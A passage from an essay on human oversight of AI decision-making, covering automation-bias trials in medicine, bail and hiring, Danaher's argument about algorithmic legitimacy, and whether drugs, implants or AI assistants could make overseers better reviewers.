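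In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's analysis first, and they scored about 9 per cent lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. One possible reason is that the doctors influenced the AI, which received their answers before it produced its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3 per cent of the time when the AI did. A doctor who sees her own diagnoses repeated may take this as confirmation. A hospital could prevent this problem by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

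Even if recording a first reading does not make Ruth a better reviewer, the record can help the hospital notice a failing model. In the heart-sound experiment, anyone who compared the participants' unaided readings with the AI's advice would have seen the two disagree more and more often. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction.

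Another remedy is to tell doctors when to be suspicious. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated their earlier design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, including deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

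This is one of the more encouraging results, though the interval includes very small benefits and the trial could not show which part of the intervention worked. "Nudge" is a slightly misleading name for it, because the traffic light averaged the assessments of three language models from different families and so gave the doctors new evidence about each recommendation. Much of the benefit may have come from these models detecting errors in the AI's advice. The doctor still had to act on the warning, but a hospital could also use it to withhold the recommendation or send the case to a specialist.

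Explanations are harder to assess because they can help people check an answer or simply persuade them to accept it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors diagnosed radiology cases with different kinds of output from a language model. When the model set out its reasoning step by step, their accuracy was 12.2 per cent higher than without the model and 7.2 per cent higher than with its standard output. In Teng and colleagues' trial, correct explanations did not significantly help medical students, and misleading ones reduced their accuracy. Practising doctors may know enough to find a faulty step in an argument, while students may only be able to tell that it sounds right. If so, explanations are most useful to experienced reviewers, who need the least help.

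### Judges, recruiters and lenders

Experiments in which judges decide real cases are rarer than the medical trials, but some exist. In Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for decisions about releasing defendants before trial. They randomly selected the cases in which the judge would see the score.

Because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a score, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released without cash bail. If the judge released fewer of these people when she saw scores, she must have imposed bail on more of them. Researchers can therefore tell whether the scores made her more accurate overall, even though they cannot mark each decision as right or wrong because nobody can observe what every defendant would have done if released.

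Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that risk scores did not improve the accuracy of a judge's decisions about cash bail. They also estimated that replacing her with either the risk score or a large language model would have led to worse decisions.

This trial is the best evidence here in favour of a human decision-maker. In the medical trials, the AI scored higher than the unaided doctors, but here the judge was more accurate than the software, so replacing her with it would have reduced accuracy. The software's advice did not make her more accurate. Her advantage may depend on the software, the place and the information available to her, such as what she hears in the courtroom.

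The estimate for software acting alone is less direct than the comparison of cases with and without scores, because the court never let the software decide. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a later randomised trial of the same instrument in Utah, where the researchers could see all the information the judges had, including the sworn statements giving the grounds for each arrest, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a decision from the reasons for it. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A judge who mostly ignores a score limits both the risk of automation bias and the score's benefit.

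Bail researchers study whether AI advice makes judges more accurate, while the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, a common reason for requiring them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

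Gaudeul and colleagues report that the overseers followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but not bias by nationality.

In an early account of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2024) emphasised that overseers "largely ignored" the AI's advice. In a later one, it emphasised that they were as likely to follow a system programmed for fairness as one that was not (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Both can be true, since people who pay little attention to advice will treat good and bad advice much the same. The 55 per cent figure is poor evidence of deference because it includes cases where the overseer would have chosen the same applicant anyway.

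Someone who reviews applications one at a time is also badly placed to detect discrimination. Any one rejected woman may have been the weaker candidate, and the bias appears only when somebody compares hundreds of decisions. An auditor with the full records or an official who receives regular totals can make that comparison.

### Written cases and older models

The bail trials took place in working courts, and the Norwegian endoscopists who found more polyps with AI were examining real patients, but most of the other evidence comes from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes this point about randomised research on language models in medicine, and tests AI suggestions during spoken consultations instead. The consultations were simulated, but the doctors received the suggestions while they were gathering information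 and forming their hypotheses.

Written cases probably understate what a doctor can contribute. She and the model read the same description, which an author has reduced to the relevant facts. She cannot examine the patient, notice that he seems confused or find out about a drug missing from his record, so she lacks most of the independent information that could justify overruling a more accurate model. Written cases may also make doctors look better than they are in practice, because in an experiment they have no queue of patients and know that someone will mark their answers.

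The sessions were also short, and an hour or so with a new system can't show whether people learn its weaknesses over several months or gradually stop checking. Errors were far more common than a hospital would tolerate from a system in use. Qazi and colleagues included errors in half of the cases, and Schlicker and colleagues eventually made all the advice wrong. Frequent errors make a small experiment possible, because a doctor who reads six cases will probably see no errors from a model that makes one in 100. But frequent errors also give participants more chances to become suspicious.

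Another weakness is that none of these experiments tested a current AI system. Goh and Everett and their colleagues used GPT-4, the first Pakistani trial used ChatGPT-4o, and the radiologists, the heart-sound participants and Vinas's doctors received advice or labels that the researchers had made up. Newer models have since replaced even ChatGPT-5.1, the newest model in any of these trials. The experiments with made-up advice or labels date less quickly, because they test how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than how good the AI is. But the comparisons between doctors and AI working alone probably understate how well current models would do on the same written cases.

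A better model makes fewer errors for the reviewer to catch, but it may also be more persuasive when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the persuasive effect of fluent, confident language as a plausible concern, but none of the studies it reviewed had tested this effect directly. Testing it with a current model's own errors, rather than planted ones, would require far more than six cases per doctor.

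## Improving the overseer: drugs, implants and AI assistants

The doctors, judges and recruiters in these experiments had no cognitive enhancement and, at most, a short course in using AI. A drug, an implant or an AI assistant of their own might make them better reviewers. In *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement* (2013), Danaher argued that biomedical enhancement could help judges, jurors and citizens follow public decisions that have become too complex for them. Three years later, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, he considered the same remedy for decisions that rely on algorithms and doubted that it would be enough.

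### The threat of algocracy

Danaher uses "algocracy" as a neutral word for government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. He asks whether such decisions are legitimate, meaning that the state has the right to enforce them. Some philosophers judge a procedure only by its results, while others ask how it treats people, for instance whether they can understand it and be heard. Danaher thinks both matter, because judging by results alone would let a court mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate, and judging by treatment alone would make a respectful procedure legitimate even if it clearly led to terrible decisions.

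His argument is modelled on one that the political philosopher David Estlund set out in order to resist it:

1. There are standards for judging public decisions that don't depend on the procedure that produced them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which decisions meet those standards.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority.
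4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority belongs to an elite who know best.

Estlund calls this "epistocracy", or rule by those who know. He rejects it because a state that coerces people owes them reasons they can understand and reasonably accept, and an elite may be unable to give them any.

Danaher replaces the elite in Estlund's argument with algorithms. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, because legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and algorithms leave less room for both. If a risk score predicted reoffending better than any judge, Estlund's first three steps would favour following it, but the defendant might then go to jail for reasons that nobody in the courtroom could explain.

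Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item on whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but they can find items only by following a route that the software plots. Danaher thinks the state owes a taxpayer or defendant more understanding than this. She needn't follow every calculation, but she should be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, because otherwise the state is not treating her as an equal.

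Governments could try to use only systems that people can understand, but Danaher sees three obstacles. Companies and agencies keep many systems secret. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and even the programmers often can't say why a system produced a particular output. New programs also run on top of older ones, so a result may depend on how dozens of programs interact. Even if programmers understood everything, the public would still depend on an elite.

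### The cost of resisting

Some critics want to block or sabotage such systems. Danaher thinks this would be hard and might be wrong. Tax authorities, for example, are short of staff, and their officials can't find every connection between different sets of financial records. An algorithm that finds more evasion raises more money for public services.

Refusing algorithms could also make government less fair. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that officials who choose whom to investigate may act on unconscious racial bias, and that software can be built without it. He suspects that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority who expect human officials to favour them. Danaher accepts that a carefully designed system might be fairer, but he does not endorse Zarsky's argument, because programmers can carry their biases into the code. In the European Commission's experiment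 with recruiters and lenders, a system programmed for fairness reduced gender bias in the final decisions.

### Whether opacity is the real problem

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) objects that Danaher's argument is too simple. He holds that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to further wrongs, such as violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. He adds that algorithms do not seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant way. The standards for human rulers therefore apply less strongly to algorithms, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new argument.

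Michigan's unemployment fraud system illustrates the first point. The state could have taken money from people's wages without a hearing even if every citizen had understood its formula. Showing each person the evidence and giving them a real chance to answer it would have reduced the damage, even if nobody understood the formula.

Volkov's second point seems weaker. Even if an algorithm has no duties, the officials who use it do. A judge owes a defendant reasons, and she can't give them if she relies on a score she doesn't understand. Opacity still matters here, but mainly because it keeps her from giving those reasons. This also lowers the standard for an improved overseer, who would need to understand enough to explain and correct the decision in front of her, which might be much less than the whole system.

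Chomanski (2022) also wants to weaken Danaher's argument. He suggests that people's inability to understand a decision counts against its legitimacy, but that the government can try to answer this objection. To examine how well human decision-makers do, he imagines a Queen Oona who judges criminal cases but is harsher when hungry and wants to please the nobles. A sage who never explains her advice makes Oona's verdicts more accurate, which seems to be an improvement. Most people would also welcome it if Oona instead became even more accurate through experience she couldn't put into words. Chomanski sees no reason to object if she could reach the same accuracy by deferring to the sage, since her reasons are equally hidden either way.

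Real judges may be closer to Oona than to the ideal. Chomanski cites a review by Goodman-Delahunty and Sporer that describes a study of bail decisions. The judges said they had weighed a complex set of factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but in practice they followed the prosecutor's recommendation. So when we compare an algorithm with a judge who accurately reports her own reasoning, we may be comparing it with a rare kind of judge.

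But a judge's stated reasons are useful even if they did not cause her decision. A defendant can challenge them on appeal, and a higher court can overturn the decision if they are bad. The sage gives the defendant nothing to challenge. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on it. The details matter here because a right to a decision that can be challenged is easier to satisfy than a right to know what went on in the decision-maker's head.

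### Human review

The simplest way to keep people involved is to give someone the power to review the algorithm. Danaher cites a 1995 European directive that gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the law professor Jason Schultz proposed a fuller version, in which the state would have to tell people when an algorithm had singled them out, let them examine the evidence and the algorithm's logic, and let them appeal to an impartial judge.

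Danaher objects, first, that the reviewer may be unable to understand the system at all. Second, if she can understand it, she will probably be a specialist or rely on one. Courts and citizens would then have to take the specialist's word for how the algorithm works, so epistocracy would replace algocracy. He accepts that people already depend on experts in this way, but regards it as a compromise that society should overcome if it can.

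The burden of understanding algorithms also falls unevenly. Chomanski imagines a city council that opens a public consultation to everyone but holds it in a place accessible only by helicopter. He thinks a government does something similar if it calls an algorithm understandable because citizens could follow it after years of technical study. Most voters have little reason to learn how a bail algorithm works, because they don't expect to be arrested. The people it affects often have the fewest resources for learning how it works.

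Short explanations reduce this burden. A bank can tell an applicant that she would have received a loan if she had earned twice as much. Chomanski replies that someone still needs technical knowledge to check that the explanation is accurate. That is true, but one auditor could check the method for everyone, and the applicant would still know what to dispute if the bank had recorded her salary wrongly.

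### Modest and radical enhancement

Danaher's 2013 article began with a proposal by Laura Klaming and Anton Vedder to improve eyewitnesses' memories with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies magnetic pulses to the brain from outside the skull. Danaher widened the idea to "epistemic enhancement", meaning any biomedical intervention intended to improve people's ability to acquire knowledge, including moral knowledge. The definition covers drugs and implants but not AI advisers.

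Danaher gives the example of a judge deciding whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a trial. American judges have to consider the evidence's methods, error rates and standing among other scientists, often in a field they never studied. A judge who could absorb and remember more would depend less on the expert whose evidence she is assessing. But if only the judge were enhanced, the defendant might find the trial even harder to follow, and the court owes him an explanation. Danaher therefore wants enhancement to be widely available.

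He also appeals to a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote is more accurate than a single voter. With three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right when all three are, or when exactly two are, which happens 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8 per cent, of the time. If enhancement raised each judge's accuracy to 70 per cent, the majority's would rise by almost 14 points, to 78.4 per cent. The gain would shrink if all three consulted the same AI model and picked up the same mistakes.

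In 2016 Danaher applied the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between modest and radical enhancement. Modest enhancement brings people up to, or slightly beyond, the best human performance, while radical enhancement gives them abilities far beyond what any human now has. Danaher argues that modest enhancement would not solve the problem of algocracy, because a system that finds patterns among billions of pieces of data may be as incomprehensible to the cleverest person as to everyone else.

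Suppose following a system's reasoning required tracking 1,000 interacting factors, and an average person could track four and an exceptional person eight. Enhancing everyone to the exceptional level would remove the inequality between people but barely reduce the gap between people and the system. Modest enhancement could therefore protect against epistocracy but not against algocracy.

This objection is strong if the overseer has to understand how the system works, but weaker if she only has to catch its mistakes. Ruth had to be awake, patient and good at reading scans to find that the strip on her patient's scan continued in the neighbouring images, but she didn't need to know how the model had calculated its probability. A modest improvement in alertness, patience or skill could help her. It would help a judge with a risk score less, because a judge cannot look at a defendant and see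 whether the estimate is right.

Danaher thinks the most viable answer may be to combine legal limits with enhancement. The law would limit governments to algorithms that the best human experts could understand, and enhancement would bring other citizens up to the experts' level. He is not optimistic, because companies and agencies would resist the limit and the necessary enhancements do not exist. Citizens would also need to be taught how the systems work, because a better memory would not give them that knowledge by itself.

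### What drugs do

The case for a drug is strongest when a reviewer is too tired to perform at her normal level. *A well-rested scalpel* reports that sleep deprivation lowers surgeons' technical performance on simulators by 11 to 32 per cent. The effect on patients is less clear, since about a third of clinical studies found more complications when surgeons were tired, while others found no significant difference.

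Caffeine seems to help a little. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Surgeons Dexterity* describes an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues in which 18 medical students used a surgical simulator. When given a placebo after a night without sleep, they took a median of 41 seconds over the task, compared with 35 when rested, and made 66 errors instead of 59. With caffeine, most of their results did not differ statistically from their rested results, but the number of errors did. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed other differences.

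*Effect of Pharmacological Enhancement on the Cognitive and Clinical Psychomotor Performance of Sleep-Deprived Doctors* (Sugden et al., 2012) reports a trial of modafinil in 39 male doctors who had gone a night without sleep. Doctors who took the drug did better than those on a placebo in tests of planning and working memory, made less impulsive decisions and redirected their attention more flexibly. They did no better on a simulator of surgical skill. A doctor reviewing scans at four in the morning might therefore benefit more than a surgeon would, though the trial did not test this. Nor did it compare modafinil with other options a hospital could consider, such as coffee, a nap or a second doctor.

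These trials are about restoring a tired person's abilities. An overseer who has to keep up with improving machines would also need drugs that help when she is rested, and the results for rested people are worse. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave people methylphenidate (the drug in Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo before they worked on "knapsack" problems, in which a person tries to maximize the total value of the items in a bag with a weight limit. The problems are hard because the number of possible selections doubles with every extra item.

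On the drugs, people took longer and tried more steps, but the value of the items they chose fell significantly. Bowman and colleagues attribute this partly to more random searching. People's chance of finding the best possible solution, about 50 per cent, did not fall significantly. The drugs also tended to reverse the ranking, with above-average performers dropping below average and weaker ones rising above it. If the same happened with reading scans, a hospital that gave the drugs to its best readers would make their performance worse.

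Franke and colleagues obtained a more favourable but qualified result in *Methylphenidate, Modafinil, and Caffeine for Cognitive Enhancement in Chess* (2017). Thirty-nine male chess players took each drug and a placebo on different occasions and played 15-minute games against a computer set to their own level. All three drugs made them think for longer, and they lost more games by running out of time. Across all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved their results, but when the researchers excluded games lost on time, players scored better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo.

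Excluding those games is a problem, because running out of time was one of the drugs' effects. Still, the drugs could plausibly help people who have time to think more slowly, which might include a reviewer writing a long report but not an emergency doctor with six patients waiting.

Better memory is the most consistent benefit in other research. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* finds no general effect of "smart drugs", and cites a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or executive function (planning and controlling one's thinking). *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate improve learning mainly when people are tested after a delay. This might help a trainee remember what she studied last week, but Ruth needs to notice what is on tonight's scan.

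None of these trials tested whether a drug makes people better at overseeing AI. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers a drug or a placebo, planting errors in the AI's advice, and counting the errors they catch and the correct advice they reject.

### Implants and merging with machines

If drugs can't close the gap, people might be tempted by something more radical, such as brain implants. Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, argued in 2017 that people would have to merge with machines to avoid becoming irrelevant. Part of the reasoning is that computers exchange information far faster than people can type or speak, so a direct connection to the brain might let people keep up.

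The implants that researchers have tested in people are much more limited, though very valuable to patients because they restore some of what illness or injury has taken away. Neuralink's first patient, a paralysed man who received his implant in 2024, used it to move a cursor and play chess on a computer. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that a woman who had lost clear speech to a degenerative disease could produce text through an implant at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Other experimental implants send signals into the brain, for example to restore some sensation of touch, but they are far from being able to convey why a piece of software denied somebody bail.

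Faster connections wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because Ruth already receives the diagnostic model's conclusion faster than she can evaluate it. If an implant sent her every number in the model's calculation in a second, she would have more data but no better idea of what it meant.

Danaher considers a deeper merger, in which people replace parts of their brains with artificial ones or upload their minds to computers. He calls this highly speculative and points out that it might not help, since an exact copy of a person would understand no more than the original. To understand the algorithms that govern them, people might have to connect their minds to those systems and to one another, and he doubts that separate individuals would survive this. The demand for legitimacy comes from respect for individuals who make their own decisions, so a merger that ended individuality would remove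 the problem by eliminating the people whom legitimacy is meant to protect.

This argument doesn't rule out every implant. One that improved working memory would leave its user a separate person, but the enhancement would be modest, so the objection about incomprehensible systems would apply again.

### AI assistants

A less drastic plan is to leave people as they are and give them their own AI systems. Danaher first considers "sousveillance", in which citizens record the authorities that monitor them, but objects that a recording provides data without an explanation. A private AI assistant could help a taxpayer understand why the tax authority's program selected her, or help a defendant question his risk score.

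Danaher doubts that this would give ordinary people much control. The most useful data belongs to governments and large companies. Most people can't build an assistant, so they would depend on whoever built it. A person who does well by deferring to her assistant is no longer taking part in the decision. He expects people would become recipients of their assistants' wisdom, with little part in shaping their own lives.

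Danaher's *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement* draws a related distinction between technologies that would improve moral behaviour with external cues that push people towards the right action and those that would change how the brain processes morally important information. He suggests that the internal kind might be politically better. Its appeal is easy to see, since a judge can follow an external prompt without understanding it. But unlike AI assistants, brain treatments that make judges wiser are not available now.

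In *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, Hughes (2018) is more hopeful. He agrees that individual citizens are badly equipped to oversee automated government, and concludes that democratic oversight must be automated too. AI and human enhancement would help citizens monitor the state, inform their debates and combine their decisions. He also argues that the choice between human institutions and algorithms is a false one, because bureaucracies have always been partly algorithmic, with officials applying written rules.

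His emphasis on collective action helps address the problem of data. A single claimant in Michigan could not have discovered how often the state's fraud system was wrong, but a trade union or legal charity might have done so by using AI to compare thousands of notices. Most claimants would still depend on specialists, though those specialists would be working for them.

Researchers have begun to test AI assistance for people who supervise AI. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the aim "amplified oversight", using AI to help people supervise systems that may be better than experts. The paper studied a narrow task, checking whether factual claims in an AI's output were true. Choosing between the AI's rating and a person's based on the AI's confidence gave better results than relying on either alone. This resembles the arrangement in which the hospital accepts the model's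 answers on easy scans and Ruth's on uncertain ones.

Giving people an AI assistant improved their accuracy further, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Showing only these leaves people to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, which helps their agency as well as their accuracy. Facts are a favourable case, though, because a search can often find a document that settles the matter, whereas no document shows whether a detained defendant would have reoffended.

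The assistant can also be wrong, so someone has to check it. An overseer who could do this unaided might not have needed the assistant, and a second assistant would need checking too. An assistant helps when it misses different errors from the ones the overseer misses. Suppose she catches 60 of a model's 100 errors and the assistant catches 50. If the assistant is equally likely to catch an error whether or not she does, it finds half of the 40 she missed, and together they catch 80. If it finds only errors she has already caught, they still catch 60, and she may search less carefully because she thinks she has help.

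An assistant from the company that built the diagnostic model may share that model's training data and blind spots. In the Pakistani trial with traffic-light warnings, the researchers combined assessments from three families of language models, which probably made shared errors less likely. A hospital can measure how much the blind spots overlap by planting errors and recording who catches which. Somebody other than the assistant has to know the right answers, but nobody has to understand how the assistant works.

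### Chess after the centaurs

Chess used to be the favourite example of people and computers working together. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any computer help. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. People called such teams "centaurs". In 2016 Danaher repeated the common view that human-computer teams played the best chess in the world.

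That claim is out of date. The strongest chess programs are now rated above 3,500 on computer rating lists, while the best human players are rated around 2,850. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but under the standard formula, a player rated 650 points below an opponent would be expected to score about 2 per cent. A player whose judgement is that much worse is very unlikely to improve the program's choice of move.

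Correspondence chess is the best place to look for anything humans can still add to chess programs, because players may use the programs and have days to think. Nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have been draws. A careful player might help by choosing an unusual opening or telling the program which lines to examine for longer, but any such help rarely changes the result.

Danaher had already noted that chess offers weak support for keeping humans involved. Citing the economist Tyler Cowen, he observed that the strongest human players were not always the best partners for a computer, because they were too inclined to second-guess it. Teams did well when the human deferred. As the programs improved, the best amount of human interference fell towards zero, as expected from weighing the gains from good overrides against the losses from bad ones.

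The chess example applies less well to hospitals and courts. Both players in a chess game can see the whole board, the rules never change and everyone agrees what counts as winning. A chess program never lacks a fact like the patient's refusal of a blood transfusion. Chess removes most of the reasons a less accurate person might be worth consulting, so it is close to a worst case for the human partner. But it does show that a partnership can work well for years and then stop being useful, even though neither partner has got worse.

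### Coercion, access and time

Even an enhancement that worked would raise the question of whether people could refuse it. Danaher uses a definition of coercion from the philosophers Robert Nozick and Alan Wertheimer, in which one person coerces another by credibly threatening to make her worse off unless she does something she wouldn't otherwise do. He argues that enhancement would be an offer rather than a threat, like the sale of a life-saving drug, because it gives a way out to people who can't understand the decisions that govern them. He adds that societies already require children to attend school, and suggests that some pressure to enhance might be acceptable for similar reasons.

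That answer works better for voters than for employees. If a hospital tells Ruth that she will lose her job unless she takes modafinil on night shifts, it is making a threat by Danaher's own definition. She can also be pressured without a threat. If her colleagues choose to take the drug and the hospital then expects more scans from everyone, Ruth is worse off for refusing, although nobody has ordered her to take it. *Use of illicit and prescription drugs for cognitive or mood enhancement* describes employers and the public as possible sources of pressure on surgeons, but says there was no scientific evidence that such pressure leads them to take drugs. It also suggests that drug use could be a way of coping with poor working conditions. If a hospital can use drugs to keep tired doctors awake, it has less reason to hire more doctors.

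Soldiers have even less freedom to refuse. *Human Augmentation* (2021), a joint paper by planners in the British and German defence ministries, argues that the winners of future wars will be those who best combine the abilities of people and machines. It says armed forces should think of the person as a "platform", like a ship or an aircraft. It also warns that adversaries may not share British and German ethical limits. That may well be true, but it makes voluntary consent harder to protect, because a soldier's refusal starts to look like a military disadvantage.

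Unequal access matters most where one person has power over another. Coffee and modafinil are fairly cheap, though many countries require a prescription for modafinil. A brain implant requires surgery, and a good AI assistant may require expensive data. If prosecutors and judges had implants and AI assistants and defendants did not, verdicts might become more accurate while defendants became less able to challenge them. Danaher's proposal would then make prosecutors and judges into the kind of elite it was meant to prevent.

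Researchers need years to show that a drug or implant is safe in healthy people, and developers can replace an AI system several times in that period. One response is to hold AI back until people have improved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, reported in a January 2024 strategy update that its leading researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares held a version of this view. They thought that people at their present level of ability should not be trying to make superhuman AI safe. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by uploading minds, and leave the problem to the smarter people who result.

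The proposal addresses Danaher's objection to modest enhancement by aiming for people far more capable than anyone alive. If the problem is too hard for present researchers, more time alone may not be enough. But uploading is speculative, and genetic changes to embryos would take about two decades to produce adult researchers. The plan therefore depends on governments stopping or greatly slowing AI development for that long, and on nobody using the new abilities to build dangerous AI sooner.

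If enhancement succeeded, a small group of enhanced researchers would tell everyone else that a superhuman AI system was safe. Other people would be unable to check the researchers' reasoning. They would have to decide whether to trust the researchers based on their track record and any independent review of their work, which is much the same evidence people now have for trusting a machine.

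## Whether there is a duty to use the better decision-maker

People who make serious decisions for others may have a duty to use the best available way of making them. If a surgeon refuses a safe drug that would have kept her alert and then injures a patient, the patient may feel wronged. But a hospital that orders her to take modafinil may wrong her. If the duty exists, it isn't obvious why it should cover drugs but not machines.

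### The surgeon's pill

Suppose a surgeon has been awake for 20 hours and a safe drug would make her less likely to make a mistake. The philosopher Nicole Vincent considers this case from the point of view of the patient's parent. Most parents would want the surgeon to take the drug, and if she didn't and the operation failed, they might think her negligent or even reckless.

*How cognitive enhancement can change our duties* (Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent, 2014) argues more cautiously that people in high-responsibility professions such as surgery and aviation may in some circumstances acquire a new duty to use enhancement techniques, if these are safe, reliable and effective. No current drug clearly meets these conditions for surgeons. Modafinil, for example, did not improve tired doctors' performance on a surgical simulator.

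Duties have changed like this before. Bestgen points out in *Nootropical law* that people did not commonly expect surgeons to use disinfectant until it was widespread and well understood, but a surgeon who operates without it today may be negligent. Professionals also accept vaccination, protective clothing and limits on drinking for the sake of others. Of these, vaccination is the most similar to taking an enhancement drug, because it acts inside the body and carries a small risk. But a surgeon might need the drug on every night shift of her career, whereas vaccinations are occasional.

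A court would not necessarily enforce such a duty. In *Must the surgeon take the pill?*, Goold and Maslen (2014) respond to calls for a moral obligation by examining the law of negligence. A patient claiming negligence must show that the surgeon fell below the legal standard of care and that this caused the injury. English courts generally accept a doctor's conduct if a responsible body of medical opinion supports it. As long as few surgeons take modafinil, a surgeon who goes without it is therefore unlikely to fall below the standard.

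Even if the standard changed, Goold and Maslen argue in *Obliging Surgeons to Enhance* (2014), a patient could almost never prove that a surgeon's failure to take one of these drugs caused the harm, given what scientists know about them. A patient who could prove that tiredness led to the mistake would still find it extremely difficult to show that modafinil would have prevented it.

Courts usually require an injured patient to show that the drug would more likely than not have prevented her injury. Suppose tired surgeons injure six patients in every 1,000 and the drug would reduce this to four. That is a large benefit, but the drug would have spared only two of the six. If nothing else distinguishes them, each can show only a one-in-three chance that it would have helped her, so all six lose. No patient can win on statistics alone unless the drug more than halves the number of injuries.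 A surgeon could therefore have a moral duty to take the drug but face no legal penalty for refusing.

A surgeon who does take the drug may find that people expect more of her. Maslen, Santoni de Sio and Faber, in *With cognitive enhancement comes great responsibility?*, ask whether professionals have a responsibility to enhance themselves and whether they acquire more responsibility once they do. The philosopher Michael Sandel has treated this growth of responsibility as a worry about enhancement. *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion* replies that such arguments wrongly assume we should not have to meet the extra responsibilities. That seems right where patients are concerned. If a hospital refused a better diagnostic model because it might later be blamed for ignoring the model's warnings, that would be a poor excuse.

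### When the better option is a machine

It is much easier to prove that a diagnostic model would have caught a doctor's mistake than that a pill would have prevented a surgeon's. Nobody can repeat an operation with a more alert surgeon, but hospitals keep their scans. If a doctor misses a bleed, the patient's lawyer can have an expert run the model on the same images and tell the court whether it flags the bleed. A hospital that goes without a better model may therefore be more exposed to lawsuits than a surgeon who goes without a pill.

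Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that once machine diagnosis is demonstrably better than doctors' own, existing malpractice (professional negligence) law will require it as the standard of care. At first, a doctor and a machine might do better together than either would alone, because they make different kinds of mistake. But Froomkin and his colleagues worry that as the machine improves, a doctor who overrules it will take a growing legal risk, and her hospital will have less reason to pay for her opinion.

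Radiologists' salaries might fall at first, which would reduce the financial pressure to replace them. Froomkin and colleagues argue that in the longer run, demand for a specialty that machines had taken over could shrink to almost nothing, and medical students who care about pay would avoid it.

Froomkin and colleagues resist this outcome for the sake of patients, not just doctors. If machines made most of the diagnoses, later systems would be trained largely on machine diagnoses, and doctors could not easily audit or understand the results. The quality of care might then fall, in which case malpractice law would have undermined the safety it exists to protect. Froomkin and colleagues therefore want to change the standard of care to require doctors to participate meaningfully in diagnosis.

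A commentary on the website of Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, objects that nobody can take doctors out of the loop, because they are the ones who judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was right. It places the real problems far in the future, when a system recommends treatments but cannot explain why they work. But a hospital could remove doctors from the decision and still employ them to check the results, as long as enough people were still training as radiologists. Some mistakes would also escape this check, because if the model finds no bleed and the hospital sends the patient home, there may be no later scan to compare.

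Requiring doctors to participate could harm present patients. In the earlier example, Ruth's review added 30 wrong diagnoses in every 1,000. A law that kept her in that role would allow those errors now to protect patients later. A hospital could keep its doctors in practice with less harm by having them read a random share of scans without seeing the model's answer, and investigating when the two disagree. That would preserve much of what Froomkin and colleagues want to protect, but it would not keep a doctor in the loop for every patient.

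### From enhancement to replacement

The debates about pills and diagnostic models can be combined into one argument. This is a reconstruction, not a quotation from either debate:

1. We should improve decision-makers for the sake of the people their decisions affect.
2. That reason favours whatever process decides best.
3. Some processes decide better without a human.
4. So, in those cases, the reason for enhancing the human is a reason for removing the human.

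Most people would agree that patients' interests are a reason to improve doctors. This reason has limits when the improvement is a drug, since the surgeon bears the side effects and her hospital could let her sleep instead. But these limits do little to protect her from being replaced by a machine, because the main objection to a compulsory pill is that it interferes with her body, which replacing her avoids. She would lose work that matters to her, but few people think a patient should accept a greater risk of injury to preserve a surgeon's job.

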